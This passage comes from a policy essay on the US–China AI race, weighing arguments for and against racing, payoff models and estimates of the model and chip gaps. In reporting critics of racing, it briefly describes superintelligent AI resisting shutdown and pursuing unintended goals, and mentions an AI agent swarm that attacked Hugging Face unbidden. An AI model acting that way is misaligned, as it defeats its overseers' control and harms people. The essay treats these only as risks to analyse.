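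But outsiders could not tell which of these the agencies were doing. The executive would assess its own compliance unless judges, or members of Congress with access to the secrets, could inspect how it used the model. Amodei suggests that giving other branches a role in oversight "may" become necessary as AI grows more powerful, but a classified model would need their oversight from the start.

The rule, at least as he worded it, does not cover a secret licensing standard, because it is about how a democracy uses AI for defense. A government that decides by unpublished criteria which models companies may release is not using AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described something close to this, an "ad-hoc licensing regime" under which government concerns had forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

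Amodei's June essay gives a better reason to object to a secret standard than the rule does. The rule could be stretched to cover one, since officials who enforce rules that nobody can read are acting a little like officials in an autocracy. Amodei would let the government block a model only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up any of these. He would also require protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which a secret standard could hardly provide.

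Amodei's rule permits the merger of leading labs that Aschenbrenner predicts, but Amodei's reasons for having a rule count against it. The merger need not resemble anything in Chinese government, and China has several competing labs of its own. Congress could also approve it after an open debate. But it would put the best AI under a single organization and whoever directed it. Amodei fears this when he writes about fingers on the button, and in June he warned that neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of the technology.

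Resemblance to an autocracy is therefore too narrow a test, because some measures escape accountability while looking nothing like Chinese government. Amodei seems to see this, since the same part of his January essay ends by calling for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone". That principle covers all three cases but is much vaguer than the rule.

The rule also leaves open who applies it. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce its own limits through its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon answered that it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its soldiers fight. But it is a poor judge of the limits on its own power over citizens, and Amodei wants legislation to set those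 limits. Congress may not act in time. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that governments are among the institutions that cannot keep up with AI.

### Is the danger from China real?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would allow military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Amodei, like Aschenbrenner in his Gulf War comparison, does not explain how a better model would lead to working weapons, and the country with the best model may not be the best at mining, manufacturing or training engineers. Jeffrey Ding is harsher and compares Anthropic's writing on China to religious dogma, partly because Anthropic appeals to privileged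 knowledge.

Amodei does describe a mechanism in his June essay, where a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" assigns 10 million to drone manufacture and another 10 million to weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. This makes a lead of years sound decisive, but it gives much less reason to think a lead of months would be, so Bauschard's objection stands for small leads.

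He also accuses Amodei of a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when he writes about China he seems to assume that it will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is weaker, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". These are two different bad outcomes, and the second does not depend on the first.

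A preemptive attack, which Aschenbrenner also takes seriously, is a more troubling possibility. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI while they still could. Amodei would presumably respond with his offer to share AI's benefits, along with talks on global coordination. Like Aschenbrenner's offer, both would reassure China only if it trusted the United States to keep its word after winning.

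*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the left-wing magazine Current Affairs' response to the January essay, attacks the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that other countries should fear aggression, whereas autocracy is an internal matter. It contrasts China's record with American wars and interventions, and considers China more trustworthy abroad. It says the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. It also complains that Amodei never discusses the "security dilemma", in which each side's defensive preparations look like aggression to the other.

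The American record is a fair objection to the assumption that a democracy's lead would be harmless to the rest of the world. A supporter of Amodei can reply that rivals' ability to retaliate limited each country's past conduct, so China's relative restraint may not predict how it would act with a decisive advantage. The same is true of the United States, though American voters and courts could still constrain their government if the limits held. Amodei also cares about what happens inside autocracies and names the Chinese people as the most likely victims of repression by AI. That is a moral reason to oppose such repression, but it is not evidence that China would attack anyone, and the magazine is right to ask for more evidence on this point.

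### Whose interests the limits serve

Amodei has a large commercial interest in his proposals. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, as Dave Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a testing requirement modeled on what it already does would cost other labs more than Anthropic. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Lawfare thinks policymakers should consider Amodei's views but advises them to remain somewhat skeptical because of his financial stake.

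Karpf mainly objects that the AI industry would be regulating itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's investors paid them well, they would not be independent. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud. He would rather see existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

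Amodei's proposal was already partly compulsory, since he asked governments to impose the evaluators on other labs. His follow-up essay goes further. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A statute like this would supply much of the government force that Karpf finds missing, but it would still have to specify who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

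Anthropic has also kept limits that hurt its business. When it refused to drop its restrictions on military use, the Pentagon blacklisted it. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht described the government as trying to derail or even destroy one of the country's leading technology companies. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said no other frontier lab had done this. Anthropic gave up revenue through the ban, although the ban also fitted its case for tougher policy on China.

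These costs are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about its limits. They are weaker evidence that the limits will last, because the company set them itself and can change them. Karpf expects it to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and shareholders who have bought into a $30 trillion market may press it to do so.

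## The case against racing at all

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want democracies to lead in AI but disagree about what a democracy may do to get ahead. Other writers think that racing to superintelligence would be a mistake even for the winner, and they make two independent arguments. Some accept what the race's promoters say about the technology's power and conclude that trying to get it first is self-defeating. Others hold that China is not running the race Americans describe, and that many of the people describing it profit from it.

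### Three ways to lose

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three dangers of racing. A rival may overtake the country that set out to win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explained in 2025 why a lead could be hard to keep. Spies can steal model weights. The labs were then thought to be at level two or three on an influential five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out a capable state that made the theft a top priority. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, so catching up takes fewer resources than going first. A country that speeds up may therefore speed up its rival. Aschenbrenner also starts from the labs' weak security and concludes that they need a lockdown.

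The danger of war is partly familiar from older arms races. Faster military AI leaves officials less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. The worst case is an attack by a country that expects to fall permanently behind.

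*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes war games in which teams played the American and Chinese governments and their technology companies. In quite a few of the games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching "radically transformative" AI. In one game, China and the Chinese company Tencent learned of a project at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and launched a joint cyberattack on it. The games are weak evidence about real governments, because players know that a game will end and that someone will win it.

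Rendall and his co-authors are unsure that a government would attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centers over work that looks harmless. But they think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

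Earlier arms races offer no precedent for losing control of the weapon itself. A superintelligent system might pursue a goal its makers never intended, resist attempts to switch it off, and harm people without malice, as a side effect. In a 2023 survey that the three cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple calculation to show how racing increases this risk. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they can do less safety work at every level of capability. Much of that work is testing whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and such tests are of little use to a lab that can't stop without falling too far behind. Legislation and public debate also take time, and AI can't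 speed them up much.

Defenders of racing can answer that researchers need the most capable models to learn anything about the most serious dangers. The two philosophers grant that this may be true of technical work on alignment, which means making AI act as its makers intend. But solving alignment would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe on their list. It would not stop a dictator from using an obedient system, or a frightened rival from starting a war.

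### Why the prize implies the danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the self-defeating argument in its purest form. They do not forecast whether superintelligence is coming or how hard it will be to control. They begin with what a person must believe in order to want a race, which is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. The rest follows in four steps:

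1. A decisive advantage has to arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene in time.
2. A nuclear-armed rival that sees such a system coming has reason to treat it as a threat to its existence. It will try to steal the technology, and if theft fails, it may attack before the leader can finish.
3. A leader that gets through this owns a machine that can defeat the armies of superpowers. Losing control of it would be catastrophic, and sudden progress leaves very little time to learn how to control it.
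4. If the leader does keep control, a few people inside the country have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in it.

The fourth step concerns a premise that the lead argument usually leaves out, that the winner is still a democracy afterwards. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could overpower China's army has to explain why the people controlling the superintelligence could not use it to overpower Congress. Katzke and Futerman add that a project developed quickly, in secret and without public input would be poorly suited to building in safeguards against this.

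The paper considers three ways a state might race without risking war. The state's rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case there is nobody to race against. The state might hide the project, but the data centers, their power supply and their staff would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a contest so close that nobody has time for safety.

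The argument is hard to reject for anyone who fully accepts its premises. Many people hold them less firmly, and a defender of racing can reply that a race might not lead to war if China's leaders do too. They could take superintelligence seriously enough to fund it but not to bomb a nuclear power over it, since retaliation would be a much more certain danger than a machine that did not yet exist.

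The third step also faces Aschenbrenner's objection that a country far enough ahead can pause for safety work. Rendall and his co-authors think this assumes too much, because China would have to let itself fall that far behind without attacking, and the American government would have to want to pause once it had the lead.

A defender of racing could instead drop the claim that the advantage would be decisive. War and loss of control then become less likely, but winning is also worth less. The most defensible claim is probably that winning would bring a large but not decisive advantage, such as better weapons and faster growth, which is close to what the *AI Action Plan* describes. Katzke and Futerman hardly dispute this. They say the United States can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence, so their argument gives little reason to oppose measures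 such as controls on chip sales.

### How much trust would restraint take?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum test whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma by scoring how each of two countries would fare from racing or holding back. They revise the scores as their argument proceeds. The scores only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
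|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Counting the dangers makes a race worse for both countries, but each still does better by racing. In the third row, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing against one that races, so a cautious government would race. Holding back is the better response to a rival that also holds back only in the last row. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on how much rivals could gain by cooperating, and the two philosophers say less about that than about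 the dangers.

Game theorists call the situation in the last row a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Each country wants to hold back only if the other does. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above one third. Katzke and Futerman also see a trust dilemma, and their payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone lower the threshold to one in nine. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the exact thresholds mean little, but a country in a trust dilemma can be better off holding back even if it isn't certain its rival will, and it needs less trust the worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint.

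Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it should build. To change that choice, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds a superintelligence to below 10 percent.

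Neither pair of writers shows that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it unrealistic. But they mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. A government that agreed, and thought a race made extinction likely enough, would rate "both race" below 0 and hold back even if its rival raced.

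### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, argues against racing to build AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, responded to Amodei's entente strategy within weeks of its publication. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the goal. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks labs are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most of their alignment work trains models not to say harmful things, rather than not to have harmful goals.

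He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not believe companies that say they have a plan but must keep it from competitors. He argues that even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AI is under control, so it should want the winner to have the plan. But a method that makes AI easier to control may also make it more useful, which would give a company a commercial reason to keep it secret.

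Tegmark's conclusion depends on the factual claim that nobody is likely to solve the control problem in time, which Katzke and Futerman avoid making. Amodei also takes the danger of losing control seriously, and by 2026 he wanted democracies to use part of their lead to reduce that danger. But someone who considers loss of control unlikely and permanent dictatorship likely will still think the arms race is worth winning. Tegmark later described a growing split among people who work on AI safety, with one camp arguing that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should build it first.

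### Who tells the story

All of this supposes that two countries are racing or soon could be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions that in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he considers it plausible that AI could at some point allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he rejects the claim that China is racing for such a lead, a story he describes as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public rhetoric or the public evidence on its investment. He calls the fiction dangerous because it destroys the trust that cooperation needs and China might start racing in response.

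In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the China argument. One of the colleagues, Yi-Ling Liu, presented much of the material in Transformer. She follows the argument from 2017 onward through congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, company submissions to the government and other journalists' reporting, and compares what companies said about China with what they were asking for.

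The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In its submission on the *AI Action Plan*, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

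*Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects similar statements from Anthropic and Google. Google described a global competition whose outcome "policy decisions will determine". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. One speaker at the hearings warned against adopting regulations like China's, and so used the comparison with China to argue against rules as well as for speed.

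Liu describes a dispute over chips in which both sides appeal to the race. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America wins. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposes strict controls and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position suits the company that holds it. Since the race can be used to justify either policy, it is probably not what decides the matter.

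In their essay of February 2026, Schneier and Sanders explain how companies can profit whoever wins. Most of their examples come from inside the United States. In 2017, broadband providers flooded a federal agency with millions of fraudulent comments against regulating them, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favor of regulation. Now citizens use AI to write to officials, and officials use it to read the messages. Neither side gains a lasting advantage, but the companies that supply the technology earn money from both. Schneier and Sanders think the same few American companies gain from the race itself. The comparison with the race against China fits a chipmaker that wants to sell to both countries better than it fits a lab such as Anthropic, which refuses Chinese-owned customers.

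### A motive is not a refutation

The companies warning that China is racing have something to sell, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people who gain nothing either way. But the warning could still be true. The claim that China is not racing needs its own evidence, such as the absence of AGI from the country's main AI plan, which Liu cites.

Liu's examples show that companies used the China argument when they had something to gain, but not that companies persuaded officials to believe it. By her own account, American fears began with the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI leadership, not with American companies. She also accepts that some advocates are sincere.

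The critics also have financial connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also paid for work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that Liu lists among the influences on President Biden's policy of containing China. These connections don't disprove her argument, just as the companies' contracts don't disprove theirs.

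A reply that is harder to answer is that a government that is not racing this year may start later, and a democracy that had slowed down because of this year's evidence would have less time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the risk depends partly on what the democracy does, because racing persuades the other side that restraint is hopeless. Liu offers a small piece of evidence for this. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the *AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is not enough to establish how Chinese leaders decide, but it shows how American talk of a race could weaken the people in China most likely to support restraint.

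### Could either side check?

Restraint also requires each country to be able to see what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by political scientists, who argue that arms control agreements are so rare because inspections that reveal whether a country is keeping its promise tend to reveal other military secrets too. The problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and the weapon is not already in use throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition. But they think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that a rival could observe from outside, and because nobody would depend on the system before it was built.

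Verification is the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's paper. Labs build more powerful general-purpose models to sell them, and the data center that trains next year's product might also train a superintelligence. Inspectors would have to judge how capable a model was going to be, which is much harder than counting missiles. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make this harder still. Rendall and his co-authors are more doubtful that states would accept the monitoring, and they expect that people could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

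Verifying an agreement not to race suits a democracy better than racing in one respect. Katzke and Futerman count whistleblowers and outside auditors among the ways to detect cheating, whereas under the lockdown Aschenbrenner recommends, a researcher who revealed a secret project could go to prison.

### What they would do instead

The critics agree much less about the alternative. Katzke and Futerman want an international agreement against developing superintelligence, with other treaties for narrower dangers such as autonomous drones. They expect it to need little enforcement once leaders understand the risks, because breaking it would start the race that everyone wanted to avoid. This argument depends heavily on leaders being rational. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries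 to a moratorium.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor cooperation in many forms, from shared safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI, with strong penalties for cheating. They are undecided about a deterrence plan from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had earlier urged America to win. Under that plan, each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. This might gain time, but if the projects became too secure to hack, countries could threaten them only with missiles.

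The United States could act on some proposals without China's agreement. Rendall and his co-authors propose that it do safety research and give away the results, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They would also bring Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. These modest steps would help even if a race had already begun.

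Tegmark wants each country to adopt binding safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers must. This distinction would be hard to apply because regulators would have to test whether people can control a system. Labs have since released agents that work for long periods on their own, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face shows that such a system can look controllable until it does something nobody asked for.

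Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues mainly want American policy to rest on an accurate picture of China, including its internal disagreements, and the two countries to work together on the risks. Schneier and Sanders would use antitrust law, human rights protections and publicly owned alternatives to corporate AI. These measures would leave a few companies with less to gain from claiming that China is racing, though they would not settle whether it is.

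## How large is the lead, and could it be decisive?

Even if China is not racing for superintelligence, it builds very good AI, and how far a democracy may go to stay ahead depends partly on how close China is. Extraordinary measures are easier to justify if the race is close and the winner's advantage would be permanent. At the end of 2026, the United States led by some months in models and several years in chips.

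### Months behind in models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a public proprietary model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

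The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grows daily until the next release, so comparisons made in the week a Chinese model comes out make the race look closer than it usually is. In July, Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap to "weeks". Three days later, the American and British governments' testing institutes published their own results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

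Most other estimates of the lag are longer than Raschka's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking skills, which matter most for a surprise attack. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang gives the leading American labs a lead of six to nine months over their Chinese counterparts. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites Stanford's AI Index, which put Anthropic's top model just 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. Such percentages are hard to interpret because gaining the last few points on a test may take a week or half a year. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all models, since each benchmark suits models from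 a particular period.

All the public comparisons leave out models that labs have built but not released. If American labs hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real gap is larger than they show.

It is also uncertain whether the lead is shrinking or growing. According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expects new American restrictions to widen the gap to as much as nine months.

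### Years behind in chips

China is much further behind in hardware. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

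The gap in total compute is smaller than the gap in production, since Chinese companies also own many foreign chips. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Wang puts the ratio at 7 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1.

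In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, because cooling limits how much power the computers can use. By this measure, the four buildings that probably hold AI chips can use 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were likely to be inside, and estimated that those already running are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or an eighth at the top of the range. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

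Smuggling makes the national totals less certain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the restrictions. That is about five times the power capacity of the four Horinger buildings. Any count that misses those chips exaggerates the American advantage.

China is years behind the United States in chips but only months behind in models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, helps explain the difference by describing three American sources that Chinese labs drew on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American labs moved to block all three. If these sources mattered as much as Parekh thinks, Chinese labs should fall further behind during 2027.

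### Who runs the most AI?

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, and American companies are buying far more of it than Chinese companies. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025.

Owning the chips does not guarantee that people will use American models, however. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind the American advantage also helps Chinese models spread. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. Many of the models Fireworks runs are Chinese. If the prize is setting the world's standards,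 as the *AI Action Plan* says, the American lead is less secure in the adoption of models than in chips.

### What nine times the compute might buy

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, tried to work out what the compute advantage is worth if American labs slow their research for safety's sake but keep deploying AI. The calculation runs:

1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
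2. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.
3. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but researchers working in parallel get in each other's way or wait for each other's results. So 3.5 times the compute might make research only 1.9 times faster.

The last two figures fit a rule that speed grows with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. An American lab could then match its rival's pace with 29 percent of its own compute and spend the rest on safety and security.

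Parrack makes a similar calculation for deployment, in which China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China spends half of its compute on research. If the United States also spends 0.5 units on research, it has 8.5 left for deployment, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American labs each spent 0.5 units, the ratio would still be 15.

These results assume that the two sides' models are equally good, that AI already does a useful share of AI research, and that China cannot get much more compute. Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its compute while American labs stay separate, that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The square-root rule gives a rough idea of how much the first two would matter, and what happens if the rule itself is too generous.

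| Case | American lab's compute relative to its rival's | American research speed relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| China pools all its compute, and the top American lab has a quarter of America's | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Chinese labs triple their compute | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Speed grows only with the cube root of compute | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Even if China pooled all its compute, any American lab with more than a ninth of US compute would still have more. A failure of export controls would do much more damage than pooling. The rule is least helpful for an accidental loss of the lead, because the figure of 1.9 depends on both countries having equally good models. If China pulled ahead, its AI researchers would be better too, and some of the American speed advantage would disappear.

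### How to lose a lead overnight

A country that does research faster can still lose its lead if its rival copies the results. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can copy American results.

One way is distillation, in which a lab sends a competitor's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The lab can only copy a model it can question, so a leader that keeps its best system private is safe from distillation until release. To block distillation of a released model, the leader has to identify its customers and watch for suspicious patterns of use. This reduces privacy somewhat, though far less than government surveillance would.

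Stealing the weights is worse, because the thief gets a finished model at once, even one the lab has never released. The thief still needs compute to run it, and a country with a ninth of the compute can run about a ninth as many copies. On Parrack's figures, an American lab researching 1.9 times as fast as the thief would rebuild a three-month lead in a little over three months, if the thief did not steal again. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China tries to catch up by stealing both weights and algorithms but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. Anthropic is less confident, and in one of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese labs reach the frontier because American officials have left gaps in the chip rules.

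The best ways to protect the lead are therefore to guard model weights, detect distillation and control chips. None of these requires merging the labs or hiding safety rules from the public.

### Can a few months be decisive?

The main reason to think a small lead could grow is that AI could speed up AI research. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts this possibility at the center of the American debate over technology controls. The gap in capability could widen even if the lead stayed the same length in months.

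Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI takes eight months to double in capability, then four months, then two, then one, and that a rival's AI follows the same path three months later. After three months, the leader's AI is about 1.3 times as capable as the rival's. After 15 months, the leader's AI has doubled four times and the rival's twice, so the leader's is four times as capable, even though the rival is still three months behind.

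If progress then levels off, the rival catches up three months later. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it uses its brief superiority to do something permanent, such as disarming the rival. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, replies that nuclear deterrence would survive. Rough arithmetic supports him. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and the chances were independent, about six would survive on average. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate above 99.99 percent for each warhead. It could not rehearse the attack, and its leaders would have to rely on a machine's prediction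 that it would work, knowing they could lose several cities if the prediction was wrong.

Aschenbrenner's best response is that the chances might not be independent. A cyberattack on the command system could disable every missile at once, so the number of warheads would not matter. But a government that feared this could disconnect its launch systems from other networks or give submarine commanders authority to fire on their own. These steps would increase the risk of accidental war, but they would also make victory without nuclear retaliation harder. Unless AI can overcome them too, a lead of months is probably not enough to disarm a nuclear power.

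No government can credibly threaten nuclear war over lost markets or a stolen database, so the leading country could still gain a great deal despite deterrence. Nor does deterrence protect citizens from their own government, since they have no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the danger from a foreign rival is smaller than the lead argument supposes, but the danger from a domestic government with the same AI is not reduced.

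### What China wants

The Chinese government does want to be a leader in AI and is investing heavily, but it is not outspending the United States in a race to superintelligence. Its 2017 plan set a target of 2030, which Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. According to an opinion piece in DC Journal, the current five-year plan makes AI a priority, the government subsidizes energy for data centers, and a "data island" at Wuhu is to receive $37 billion. The same piece cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $70 billion in capital spending. By comparison, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings.

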